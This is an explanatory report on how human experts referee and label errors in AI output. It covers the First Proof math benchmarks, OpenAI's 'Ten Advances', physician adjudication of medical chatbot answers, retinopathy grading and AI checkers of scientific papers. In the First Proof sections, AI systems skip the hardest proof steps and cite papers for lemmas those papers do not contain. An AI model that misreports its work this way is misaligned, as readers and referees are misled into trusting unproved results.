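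The organisers had planned a quick experiment with no funding and no formal grading. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, and some were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the next round, the organisers decided to run the AI systems themselves and recruit referees.

### How the second batch worked

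*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert refereed each proof. The contributors then tried their problems on several AI models, and the organisers dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published results. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten, so the set was probably harder for AI than a random selection of research problems.

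The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and have them check and improve the work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. The organisers received 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6.

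The contributors suggested referees from their own fields, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all. The organisers replaced the names of the AI systems with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask one another to clarify a point of mathematics, but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then read their reports and gave each solution one of four grades.

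| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Objections only to style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Poor citations or writing, or a few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Rejected | A strategy that nobody can clearly salvage | 19 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed by receiving one of the top two grades. ProofCouncil had six passes, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT had five each, and Momus had one, though its team reports that technical faults corrupted its run. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best solutions to problems 8 and 10 needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4.

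A proof can pass and still contain an error. The organisers told referees never to grade a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. That grade therefore covers both correct proofs that fail to credit earlier work and proofs with a small mathematical error. A researcher collecting flawed proofs would have to read the referees' reports to tell the two apart.

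Problem 3 further complicates the meaning of a pass. Suppose each coin in a set lands heads with probability p, and the coins have weights that add up to 1. The problem asks for which p there is always a probability of at least p that the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p, whatever the weights are. This condition fails for p = 0.4. With three equal weights, at least two coins must land heads to reach a total weight of 0.4, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%, which is less than the required 40%.

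The contributors don't have a complete answer either. They proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for other values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and found counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Neither proof covers p = 0.3. All three referees asked ProofCouncil only for minor revisions, so the pass here means that they accepted what it had proved, which is only part of the answer.

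### The hardest step, cited instead of proved

ChatGPT claimed much more on the same problem. It reduced the problem, for all cases from 0 to 1/3, to two lemmas, and the reduction seems correct. But the lemmas contain all the difficulty, and ChatGPT attributed them to papers that don't contain them. According to the referees, even a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply a version of another open conjecture.

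UCLA's harness relied on a similar lemma, which the referees proved false by constructing a counterexample. For ChatGPT's lemmas, they could show only that the cited papers don't state them and that they don't follow from those papers by any obvious argument.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems repeatedly worked through routine steps in great detail but skipped the most difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that doesn't contain the result. One solution to problem 9 even explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It credited the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

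A reviewer who samples a few steps of proofs like these can easily miss the error. If one step in 40 is wrong and the reviewer checks ten at random, the chance of including the wrong one is only 25%. The careful detail in the other steps may also make the proof look more trustworthy than it is. Starting with the step on which everything depends and looking up its source would be better, but a reviewer needs to know the subject to recognise that step.

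A proof can be correct even if it cites the wrong source. In problem 2, ChatGPT claimed that a 1930 construction of a Möbius band, a strip of paper joined with a half twist, was smoother than it is. Other mathematicians had published a smooth construction in 1977, so ChatGPT only needed a different reference, and its solution passed. The referees could tell that only the citation was wrong because they knew the literature.

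ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 contains the clearest example of a subtle error. The problem is whether a system that changes randomly over time can have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over the system's states that stays the same as the system evolves. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that it cannot. The proof cites a known result as if it applied from every starting state, but the result applies only from almost every one, meaning all except a set of states to which a given invariant measure assigns probability zero.

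A toy example shows why leaving out states with probability zero ruins the proof. Suppose a system has two states, A and B, and never leaves the state it starts in. A distribution with all its probability on A never changes, and neither does one with all its probability on B, so both are invariant measures. The first measure gives B probability zero, so a result about "almost every" state under that measure can ignore B, even though the second measure puts all its probability there. The weaker result therefore doesn't rule out a second invariant measure, which ChatGPT had to do.

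All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. All three also rated ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem essentially flawless, even though it took a different route from the contributors' proof, so they weren't simply comparing solutions with that proof.

### A gap that referees could not agree how to grade

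Problem 8 is about matroids, structures that record which sets of objects, such as vectors, are independent. ProofCouncil's solution depends on a claim it presents as known. It cites two works for the claim, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees concluded that the claim isn't in the literature, though they thought it was probably true. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof and came up with some ideas for one.

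They then debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. They agreed that it had a major gap that would take substantial work to fill. They couldn't tell whether the strategy could be saved, and reading the solution more carefully would not have helped, because the answer depended on mathematics that nobody had done yet. The editors rejected the solution.

This means the grade partly depends on how easily a referee can think of a repair. Two referees who find the same gap may grade it differently because one of them sees a way to close it. The disagreement over problem 8 doesn't matter for a study that only needs to label proofs correct or faulty, because both grades are failing.

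Disagreements over whether a solution needs minor or major revisions matter because that choice decides whether it passes. In doubtful cases, the organisers told referees to ask for minor revisions only if they were confident enough that a mathematician in the field could fix the error that nobody would need to review the correction. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* still calls the threshold "somewhat murky" and gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

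The editorial decisions give that system, ProofCouncil, a score of six, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) also reports six. In October, however, First Proof (2026) described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than in the previous batch, which implies a previous score of seven. The difference may come from problem 6, for which ProofCouncil's solution was missing because of a technical fault. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved that problem.

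### What blind refereeing leaves in place

Hiding the systems' identities keeps referees from favouring a particular company or university, or trusting a proof because of a system's reputation, but they still know that an AI wrote every solution. Referees who expect invented citations may search harder for them, or lose patience with an awkward but correct argument. METR's study of code patches included human-written patches for comparison. First Proof had its human proofs refereed separately, by one expert each, so its results include no comparable figure for human work.

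The organisers also could not hide everyone's identity. One referee of problem 2 was shocked that a solution cited other papers but not "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, so he was evidently grading solutions to it. He was also the person most likely to notice that several solutions followed his paper closely, down to its notation. A contributor who referees knows the subject better than anyone, but may be less open to a proof that differs from his own.

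The referees also had little time, and tired referees working quickly will miss some errors. Each of the 39 solutions had two or three referees, so the 30 referees had to write between 78 and 117 reports, or about three or four each, in a two-day meeting. Scientific American quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calling the grading of AI solutions "painful, thankless", and puts the usual time for reviewing a mathematical proof at half a year or more.

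The solutions were also hard to read. One used "admissible" throughout without defining it, and none of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 had diagrams, which mathematicians in those areas rely on. A referee who gave a solution to problem 6 the top grade, essentially flawless, still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", so even that grade leaves more room for an undetected error than its name suggests.

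Nobody knows how many errors every referee missed, but researchers could make a rough estimate from the overlap between reports. Suppose one referee finds 12 errors in a set of proofs and another finds 10, including 8 of the first referee's 12. The second referee has then found two-thirds of the errors that the first found. If the second also found two-thirds of all the errors, the 10 they found imply a total of 15. Together the two referees found 14 different errors, so one would still be missing.

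This calculation assumes that an error one referee misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. But both referees tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the true number would be higher than the estimate. Researchers could test the referees more directly by planting errors in some of the human proofs and adding those proofs to the pile.

First Proof publishes every solution and referee report, so later readers can look for errors the referees missed. Open discussion of this kind helped change OpenAI's mind about problem 2 in the first batch.

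### The third batch

The organisers changed the grading again for the third batch, whose results appeared on 14 October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof with poor citations therefore no longer gets the same grade as one with a small mathematical error.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tests another AI system on the same ten problems, reports that the correctness scores run from −1 to 1 and that a solution counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5.

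 The counts below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* too.

| System | Main AI model | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem. But the problems were new and the rule for passing had changed, so the rise since June is only a rough measure of progress.

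First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. A system that declines a problem scores zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise the expected score only if it was more likely than not to be correct. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Such a rule spares referees some proofs that are unlikely to be correct, but the wrong proofs that remain are those a system rated as worth submitting despite the penalty, and they may be harder to detect.

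First Proof publishes the average of the referees' scores. If two referees score a proof 1 and a third scores it −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails, whereas a majority vote would have passed it. With two referees, though, scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5, which is enough to pass.

### A reversed condition in "Ten Advances"

Most AI-written proofs never go before a panel like this. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a 249-page document with ten results by one of its models. One chapter is about games in which two players receive separate questions and win if their answers together satisfy a rule. The players can't communicate, but they may share entangled particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways otherwise impossible.

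Suppose their best chance of winning one game is 1 − ε. If they play n games one after another, their chance of winning all of them is (1 − ε)ⁿ. But if they receive all n pairs of questions at once, they can coordinate across the games and may do better. The chapter's theorem limits how much better. As MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, states it, the chance of winning all n games is at most

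exp(−c · ε¹³ · n / (ε + ln(|A||B|))),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of possible answers for each player and c is a positive constant. The chance therefore falls exponentially as n grows. Henry Yuen had earlier proved a slower, polynomial decline for these games. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, responded with "Wow", but he called his post initial thoughts, and it was not a referee's report.

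Later in August, Sienicki and Sienicki published a note reporting that the proof of one lemma in the document states a condition backwards. In First Proof's terms, such an error could lead to minor revisions or to rejection, and a reader has to follow the surrounding argument to find out which. Suppose a proof says that x² is at least x because the positive number x is at most 1, when the condition should be that x is at least 1. If the rest of the proof guarantees that x is at least 1, correcting one symbol repairs the step. If x is in fact at most 1, the conclusion fails for every x below 1, along with anything that depends on it. On its own, the note counts as one referee's report.

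According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each of the ten results came with a proof that a machine can check. If the formal statement matches the chapter's theorem, the theorem is true even if the lemma in the written proof is wrong. A study would therefore have to decide whether its label applies to the theorem or to the written proof.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within days of OpenAI's much larger release in October. They consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. They found that 42% of the results, which concern 372 problems, had complete Lean proofs, leaving about 215 without one. At the pace of First Proof's second batch, refereeing those would take about 165 specialists two full days.

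## Medical chatbot answers: physicians adjudicating suspected errors

A physician who rejects a medical answer can seldom point to the step that fails, as a referee usually can with a proof. No test suite or proof checker covers medical answers, published sources may not mention the point in question, and physicians draw on experience that they can't always cite. Researchers therefore rely on adjudication. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) recorded each stage of the process, from an adjudicator's first opinion to the final label.

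The study used 541 chatbot answers to questions a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote 401 of the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140, with instructions to include a factual error. A simple rule split each answer into passages at line breaks, and 2,161 of these passages contained a factual claim.

### What the first readers missed

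Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers read the answers first. The students and researchers had to consult at least one source, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. Of the 1,741 passages read by two or more people, readers disagreed about 402 and unanimously reported an error in only six.

An individual first reader found 21% of the errors that physicians later labeled. The medical professionals found 12%, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups read different passages, so these figures don't reliably rank them. However, Cecil and Freedman suggest the professionals may have done worse because they relied more on their own knowledge.

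The readers also rated each answer as a whole. Some answers had only one or two passages, all of which turned out to contain errors, and the most common rating for these answers was "fully accurate."

### How a passage reached the adjudicators

Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 check the passages and give a short reason for each error it reported. It served as an AI critic, though they call it a judge. A passage went to adjudication only if there was reason to suspect an error.

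| Reason for suspicion | Passages |
|---|---|
| First readers disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| GPT-4.1 should have inserted an error, but nobody reported one | 35 |
| First readers reported an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Two groups then adjudicated all 834 passages separately. Twenty-one general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, relied on their medical training and experience, while 156 fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, compared the passages with published sources. Most passages had one adjudicator from each group.

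### From first opinion to final label

Adjudicators in both groups first gave an opinion without seeing any comments. They could report a major error, a minor error or no error, or say that they couldn't judge the passage without research. They then read the objections from the first readers or GPT-5.

The procedures differed from this point. The physicians didn't have to do any research, but those who had seen no error, or couldn't tell whether there was one, answered a further question that began "Assuming the comments are correct". The fact-checkers had to look for a trusted source, copy the relevant sentences, and say whether this evidence supported the passage and the comments.

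The table shows shares of all the decisions in each group.

| First opinion | Physicians | Physicians who reported an error in the end | Fact-checkers | Fact-checkers whose evidence indicated an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 65% | 65% | 47% | 44% |
| Needs research | 12% | 12% | 35% | 23% |
| No error | 22% | 8% | 18% | 4% |

In total, 85% of the physicians' decisions and 75% of the fact-checkers' ended as "error". The fact-checkers' total is slightly higher than you would expect from the last column because Cecil and Freedman also counted some passages as faulty when the evidence supported a comment about them.

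The middle row shows a weakness in the physicians' labels. Physicians who had said they needed to do research did none, but still reported an error in all but two passages. The fact-checkers who needed to do research did it, and in almost a quarter of these cases they found evidence that the passage was correct. The physicians were judging whether the passage contained an error, assuming the comment was correct. When a comment says that a dose is ten times too high, a physician has to report an error on that assumption, even without knowing the right dose. About 12 points of the 85% therefore come from objections that the physicians had said they couldn't assess.

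The procedure also made it easier for comments to add reports of errors than to remove them. Physicians who initially reported an error didn't get the second question, although they could go back and change their answer.

Some of the changes from "no error" to "error" look well founded. One chatbot wrote that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can cause greasy stools because the body fails to absorb fat. A physician saw no error at first. GPT-5 had objected that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't typically cause greasy stools. The physician then wrote "I was initially wrong" and explained that the body absorbs fat much higher up in the gut. GPT-5's comment gave a reason that the physician could check against what they already knew. As with CriticGPT, though, a persuasive false comment could have had the same effect.

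### One passage, two verdicts

The physicians and fact-checkers agreed on about 73% of the passages. On the rest, the physicians reported an error about twice as often as the fact-checkers did.

In one case, a physician considered a claim correct after a fact-checker had judged it false. A chatbot had written that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major hospitals and concluded that the chatbot had made it up. That evidence is weak, because a hospital's page for patients doesn't list every possible complication. But the physician cited no source, so an outsider can't check the physician's verdict.

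Two adjudicators can also assign the same label for conflicting reasons. Another chatbot wrote that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard number of calories. GPT-5 objected to this figure and to several product recommendations. The fact-checker agreed that the figure was wrong, citing a children's hospital that says many teenagers need 30–50% more calories than usual. The physician thought that many children do need two to three times the usual amount, but accepted most of the other objections. Both recorded a major error. Under that shared label, a reviewer who objected only to the calorie figure would be counted as successful, although the physician thought the figure was right.

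Agreement within each group was also weaker than it looks. Two physicians judged 114 of the passages and agreed on 81%, but because they said "error" 89% of the time, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.05. All of these passages were already suspected of containing errors, so the physicians might agree better on a random selection.

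### What the unsuspected passages could hide

Excluding passages on which two adjudicators from the same group disagreed, the physicians found errors in 692 of the 834 passages (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). Cecil and Freedman chose these passages because they showed signs of error, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often chatbot answers contain errors. If every other passage were correct, 32% of all 2,161 passages would contain an error by the physicians' count. If 10% of the roughly 1,300 unsuspected passages also contained an error, the share would be 38%. Neither share would apply to ordinary chatbot use, because GPT-4.1 had inserted errors on purpose.

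Nobody adjudicated a random sample of the unsuspected passages, so the number of errors in them is unknown, though there are signs that it isn't zero. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times with the same instructions. These runs had a precision of 82–83% against the physicians' labels, compared with 90% for the original GPT-5 run. The new runs flagged some passages that nobody had suspected before, and each of these flags counted as a false alarm under the existing labels. Adjudicators had upheld most of the original flags, so some of the new ones are probably correct too.

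MedExpert is a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which experts marked the errors. Cecil and Freedman gave physicians 65 passages that GPT-5 had flagged as faulty but the experts had not marked. The physicians found errors in 51 of them (78%). One passage called bleeding normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb. Another wrongly said the patient's feet go in stirrups, which a physician considered a minor error. The experts were looking for potential harm, so they may have noticed minor errors like this one and left them unmarked. The physicians also rejected 27 of 59 errors that the experts had marked and GPT-5 had not flagged, so the experts may have marked some correct passages as well as missing real errors.

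Medical laboratories face the same problem when they evaluate a new test for an infection. If a laboratory compares the new test with an established one and rechecks only the samples on which they differ, rechecking can raise the new test's score but never lower it, because every difference initially counts against the new test. The laboratory never rechecks infections that both tests miss. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, researchers typically advise against this practice because it gives biased estimates.

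*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* evaluates a new test for respiratory infections. A third test agreed with the new one on 55 of 86 disputed results. The evaluators reported this but didn't change any labels, because the third test was run only on the disputed results and could itself be wrong.

GPT-5's scores depended heavily on adjudication. On the passages where all first readers agreed, only 2% of its error reports matched their labels. Once the labels included the physicians' verdicts, 90% did. The 2% figure was clearly far too low, since the readers had missed so many errors. The 90% figure may be too high, because some of the verdicts were based on the assumption that GPT-5's comments were correct.

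Physicians could check a random sample of the unsuspected passages to estimate how many contain errors. If they checked 100 and found errors in five, the estimate for all 1,300 would be about 65 passages with errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 150. The physicians should judge these passages mixed in with suspected ones and before seeing any comments.

### Discussion instead of a vote: grading eye disease

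Adjudication was an established way to label medical images before researchers used it for chatbot answers. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured what it adds to a majority vote in grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The disease's earliest sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot in a photograph.

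Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale. They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted the same grade.

| Grade after discussion | Images | Majority vote was lower | Majority vote was the same | Majority vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 0 | 1,469 | 9 |
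| Mild | 125 | 58 | 62 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 25 | 118 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 16 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The discussion changed 113 grades, about 6% of the total, and raised 97 of them. The effect was largest for mild disease, where the majority had seen nothing wrong in 58 of 125 images. If only one specialist notices a red dot, the eye is graded healthy under a majority vote, but in a discussion that specialist can point to the dot and the others can look again.

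Individual specialists found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote found 88%. Voting helped here because each specialist recognised most cases, unlike ordinary reviewers faced with subtle errors. But the majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases that the specialists eventually identified.

The study had no independent test of which grade was right, so it doesn't prove that every changed grade was an improvement. A confident specialist may have persuaded two others who had been correct. The specialists also discussed only the images on which their first grades differed, so they didn't catch any dot that all three had overlooked in the other images. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators likewise examined only cases that were already in doubt.

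Some disagreements came from clear mistakes and others from matters of definition. Krause and colleagues had a retina specialist examine 193 images on which a majority of three general ophthalmologists differed from the final grade. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these differences, and artifacts, such as a dust spot on the lens that looks like a sign of disease, accounted for another 20%. A specialist can confirm that kind of mistake by finding the same spot in photographs of other patients. Another 13% concerned the extent of the damage. The retina specialists had found that the official definitions didn't always settle where one grade ends and the next begins, so they agreed on more precise boundaries among themselves. A doctor who draws the line elsewhere gives a different grade without having overlooked anything.

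Better labels can also show improvements that majority-vote labels miss. Krause and colleagues tested an AI model on images of increasing resolution and measured how often it would rank a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. For mild or worse disease, this figure rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the grades from the discussion, but by less than 0.01 when they used the majority grades. The sharper images probably helped the model find faint signs of disease that the majority had overlooked, and those findings didn't count as correct under the majority grades.

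### Ten physicians who never conferred

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had physicians judge AI answers without discussing their verdicts. Five AI models each answered 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. The physicians, who could see the flashcard's own answer, marked each of the 19,000 AI answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

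All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Each pair of physicians agreed on an average of 84.1% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.612. That percentage is close to the 81% in Cecil and Freedman's study, but chance alone would have produced only about 59% agreement here, because the physicians used both verdicts often. Agreement was also easier because the answers were not chosen for being disputed and the flashcard showed the expected answer. However, a wrong flashcard could have misled all ten physicians at once, like a faulty answer key in FrontierMath.

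For the other 3,600 questions, two physicians marked the answers, and a tenth physician joined them if any answer had no majority. The tenth physician's vote settled the label for 2,537 of the 2,770 answers that lacked one. This high rate is little evidence that the labels are right. When two physicians are split, a third vote for "correct" or "incorrect" always creates a majority, so the tenth physician effectively decided those cases alone.

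Abstentions could leave a label based on a single vote, because if one of two physicians abstained, the other's vote counted as the majority. The tenth physician marked all five answers to a question, including those that already had a label, and this produced 120 new ties. The earlier label on each of those answers must have been based on one vote. Abstentions were also more common on hard questions (a median rate of 14% on the hardest and 3% on the easiest), so labels for the hardest answers tended to depend on fewer opinions.

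The three panels made different choices, and these determine what their labels mean.

| | Cecil and Freedman | Krause and colleagues | Philipp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion | Independent, before comments | Independent | Independent |
| Discussion | None, but adjudicators read comments | Until all three agreed | None |
| Outside evidence | Required for fact-checkers only | None beyond the photograph | The flashcard's answer |
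| Unresolved cases | Left out | None allowed | Left out |

Recording independent first opinions makes it possible to see what a later step changes. If Krause and colleagues had recorded only the final grades, nobody could tell that 58 cases of mild disease had nearly been graded as healthy. Discussion can correct an oversight that someone on the panel has noticed, but the final agreement no longer counts as three separate pieces of evidence. Requiring a consensus may also hide real disagreement.

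Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible medical actions, such as ordering a urine test, on whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Each action received three ratings. They report 95.5% agreement, much higher than in the other studies, but they counted ratings as agreeing if they were no more than two points apart.

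### Missing facts and real clinical disagreement

Physicians can disagree without either of them making a mistake. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and a chatbot recommends waiting a day or two. This may be reasonable for a healthy ten-year-old but dangerous for a newborn. If the question doesn't give the child's age, two physicians who imagine different children will reach different verdicts, and adding the age would resolve the disagreement. Two physicians who know all the facts might also prefer different treatments because the research is inconclusive, in which case more detail about the patient wouldn't help.

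*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) compared these two sources of disagreement. HealthBench is a benchmark in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a given criterion, such as referring an emergency to proper care. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For some of the questions, another group of physicians had recorded the kind of uncertainty involved.

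| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information would not remove | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as much when the question lacked information, so researchers could prevent some disputes by writing more complete questions. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should mention an open medical question even if they would answer it differently. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has other causes.

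One possible cause is that physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so it's impossible to tell how many of the disputes would have come out differently if the same physicians had judged again. In 94% of cases, only two physicians gave a judgment, so a split left no majority.

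If physicians split on whether an AI answer contains an error, researchers would need to supply any missing facts and ask the same physicians again before treating the split as a real clinical disagreement. If the split remains, labeling the answer either "error" or "no error" is misleading. Recording each physician's vote would let a study distinguish an answer that every physician rejects from one that a minority accepts.

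Leaving such cases out, as Cecil and Freedman do, and as Philipp and colleagues do, avoids forcing a verdict, but it may make reviewers tested on the remaining passages seem better at finding errors than they are. Some of the excluded passages may contain a subtle error that only one physician recognised, and ordinary reviewers are most likely to miss errors of that kind.

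## Scientific papers: experts and authors confirming errors that AI reports

The physicians in Cecil and Freedman's study often had to judge objections that GPT-5 raised. Researchers now check scientific papers in the same way, with an AI model reporting errors and a person deciding which reports are true. People wrote these papers, and most have passed peer review, so the reviewers probably missed any serious error that remains.

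Someone has to check the errors that an AI reports. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models on articles from eight journals. All three reported "clear errors" in most of the articles, and Gemma 3 did so in almost all of them. A spot check found that some of these reports were wrong, some were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible. A study that used such reports as reference labels would mark nearly every article as faulty.

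### A checker for published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two major AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The checker first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and tables that contradict the text. Its instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as whether the work is new. In a second pass, it rechecks each mistake and discards apparent false alarms. It also marks as potentially substantive any mistake that could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

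The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. To find out how many were real, Bianchi and colleagues randomly chose 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake and assigned them to members of their own team. The team confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes reported in these papers, a precision of 83.2%.

Some of these confirmations amount to proof. One paper had a theorem about AI models that turn a graph, a network of nodes, into a single summary. It claimed that different graphs always get different summaries, provided that no step of the calculation gives two different inputs the same output. The checker objected that the last step receives only an unordered collection of node values, so the proof could not assume that it knew which value belonged to which node. The human reviewer then found a counterexample:

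| | Values before the calculation | Values after it | Collection used for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second graph | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Each graph has two unconnected nodes, and the calculation swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The graphs are different but get the same summary, so the theorem is false. Anyone can confirm this without trusting the checker or the reviewer.

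Other mistakes were easy to confirm and mattered less. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Mistakes in formulas and proofs made up 54% of all reports, mistakes in the text 31%, those in tables and figures 9%, and wrong cross-references 5%. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from the software that converts a PDF into text. In one case the software dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong.

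The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes (33%) substantive. That share is probably too high for AI papers in general, because Bianchi and colleagues sampled only papers in which the checker had reported a substantive mistake. In the full set, the checker reported substantive mistakes in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. Whether a mistake is substantive is also partly a matter of opinion. Of the 100 confirmed mistakes that the checker or the reviewers classified as substantive, they agreed on only 62.

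The 83.2% precision is also less reliable because the people who confirmed the reports had built the checker and read its explanations before deciding. A persuasive explanation could have misled them, as with the critiques of "flawless" answers in the CriticGPT study. This is less likely when a report concerns a calculation that the reader can redo.

### Why precision doesn't reveal missed errors

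Bianchi and colleagues' reviewers examined only what the checker had reported, and nobody was asked to look for other errors. The 263 confirmed mistakes are therefore compatible with very different detection rates, as these invented totals show.

| Real errors in the 60 papers | Reported | Missed | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 263 | 37 | 83% | 88% |
| 600 | 263 | 337 | 83% | 44% |
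| 2,000 | 263 | 1,737 | 83% | 13% |

Precision is the same in every row because it is calculated only from the 316 reports. Having more experts check those reports would make the 83% more reliable, but it wouldn't show how many errors the AI missed.

Bianchi and colleagues measured detection separately by planting errors in five papers that team members had co-written. They made three altered copies of each paper, with six errors per copy. The checker found an average of 60% of the 90 errors over three runs. It did best on formulas and proofs (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

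The planted mistakes ranged from simple miscalculations to errors in advanced mathematics. As with OpenAI's inserted bugs, the detection rate may differ for natural errors. The checker may also have trouble noticing when something is missing from a paper. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that every AI system missed were all omissions.

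A more precise model can miss more errors. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models detect mismatches between a paper and its code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 94.6% and found 41.1% of the known mismatches, while GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and found 51.2%. The known mismatches include only those that were already labeled or that a model reported and were then confirmed, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

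Missed errors also complicate comparisons over time. The checker reported 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that mistakes have become more common. The rise remained when they checked only each paper's first ten pages, so longer appendices can't be the only cause. But their conclusion also depends on the checker having about the same precision and detection rate for old and new papers, which a single precision figure for 60 papers from several years can't establish.

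### Forty-five scientists judge single criticisms

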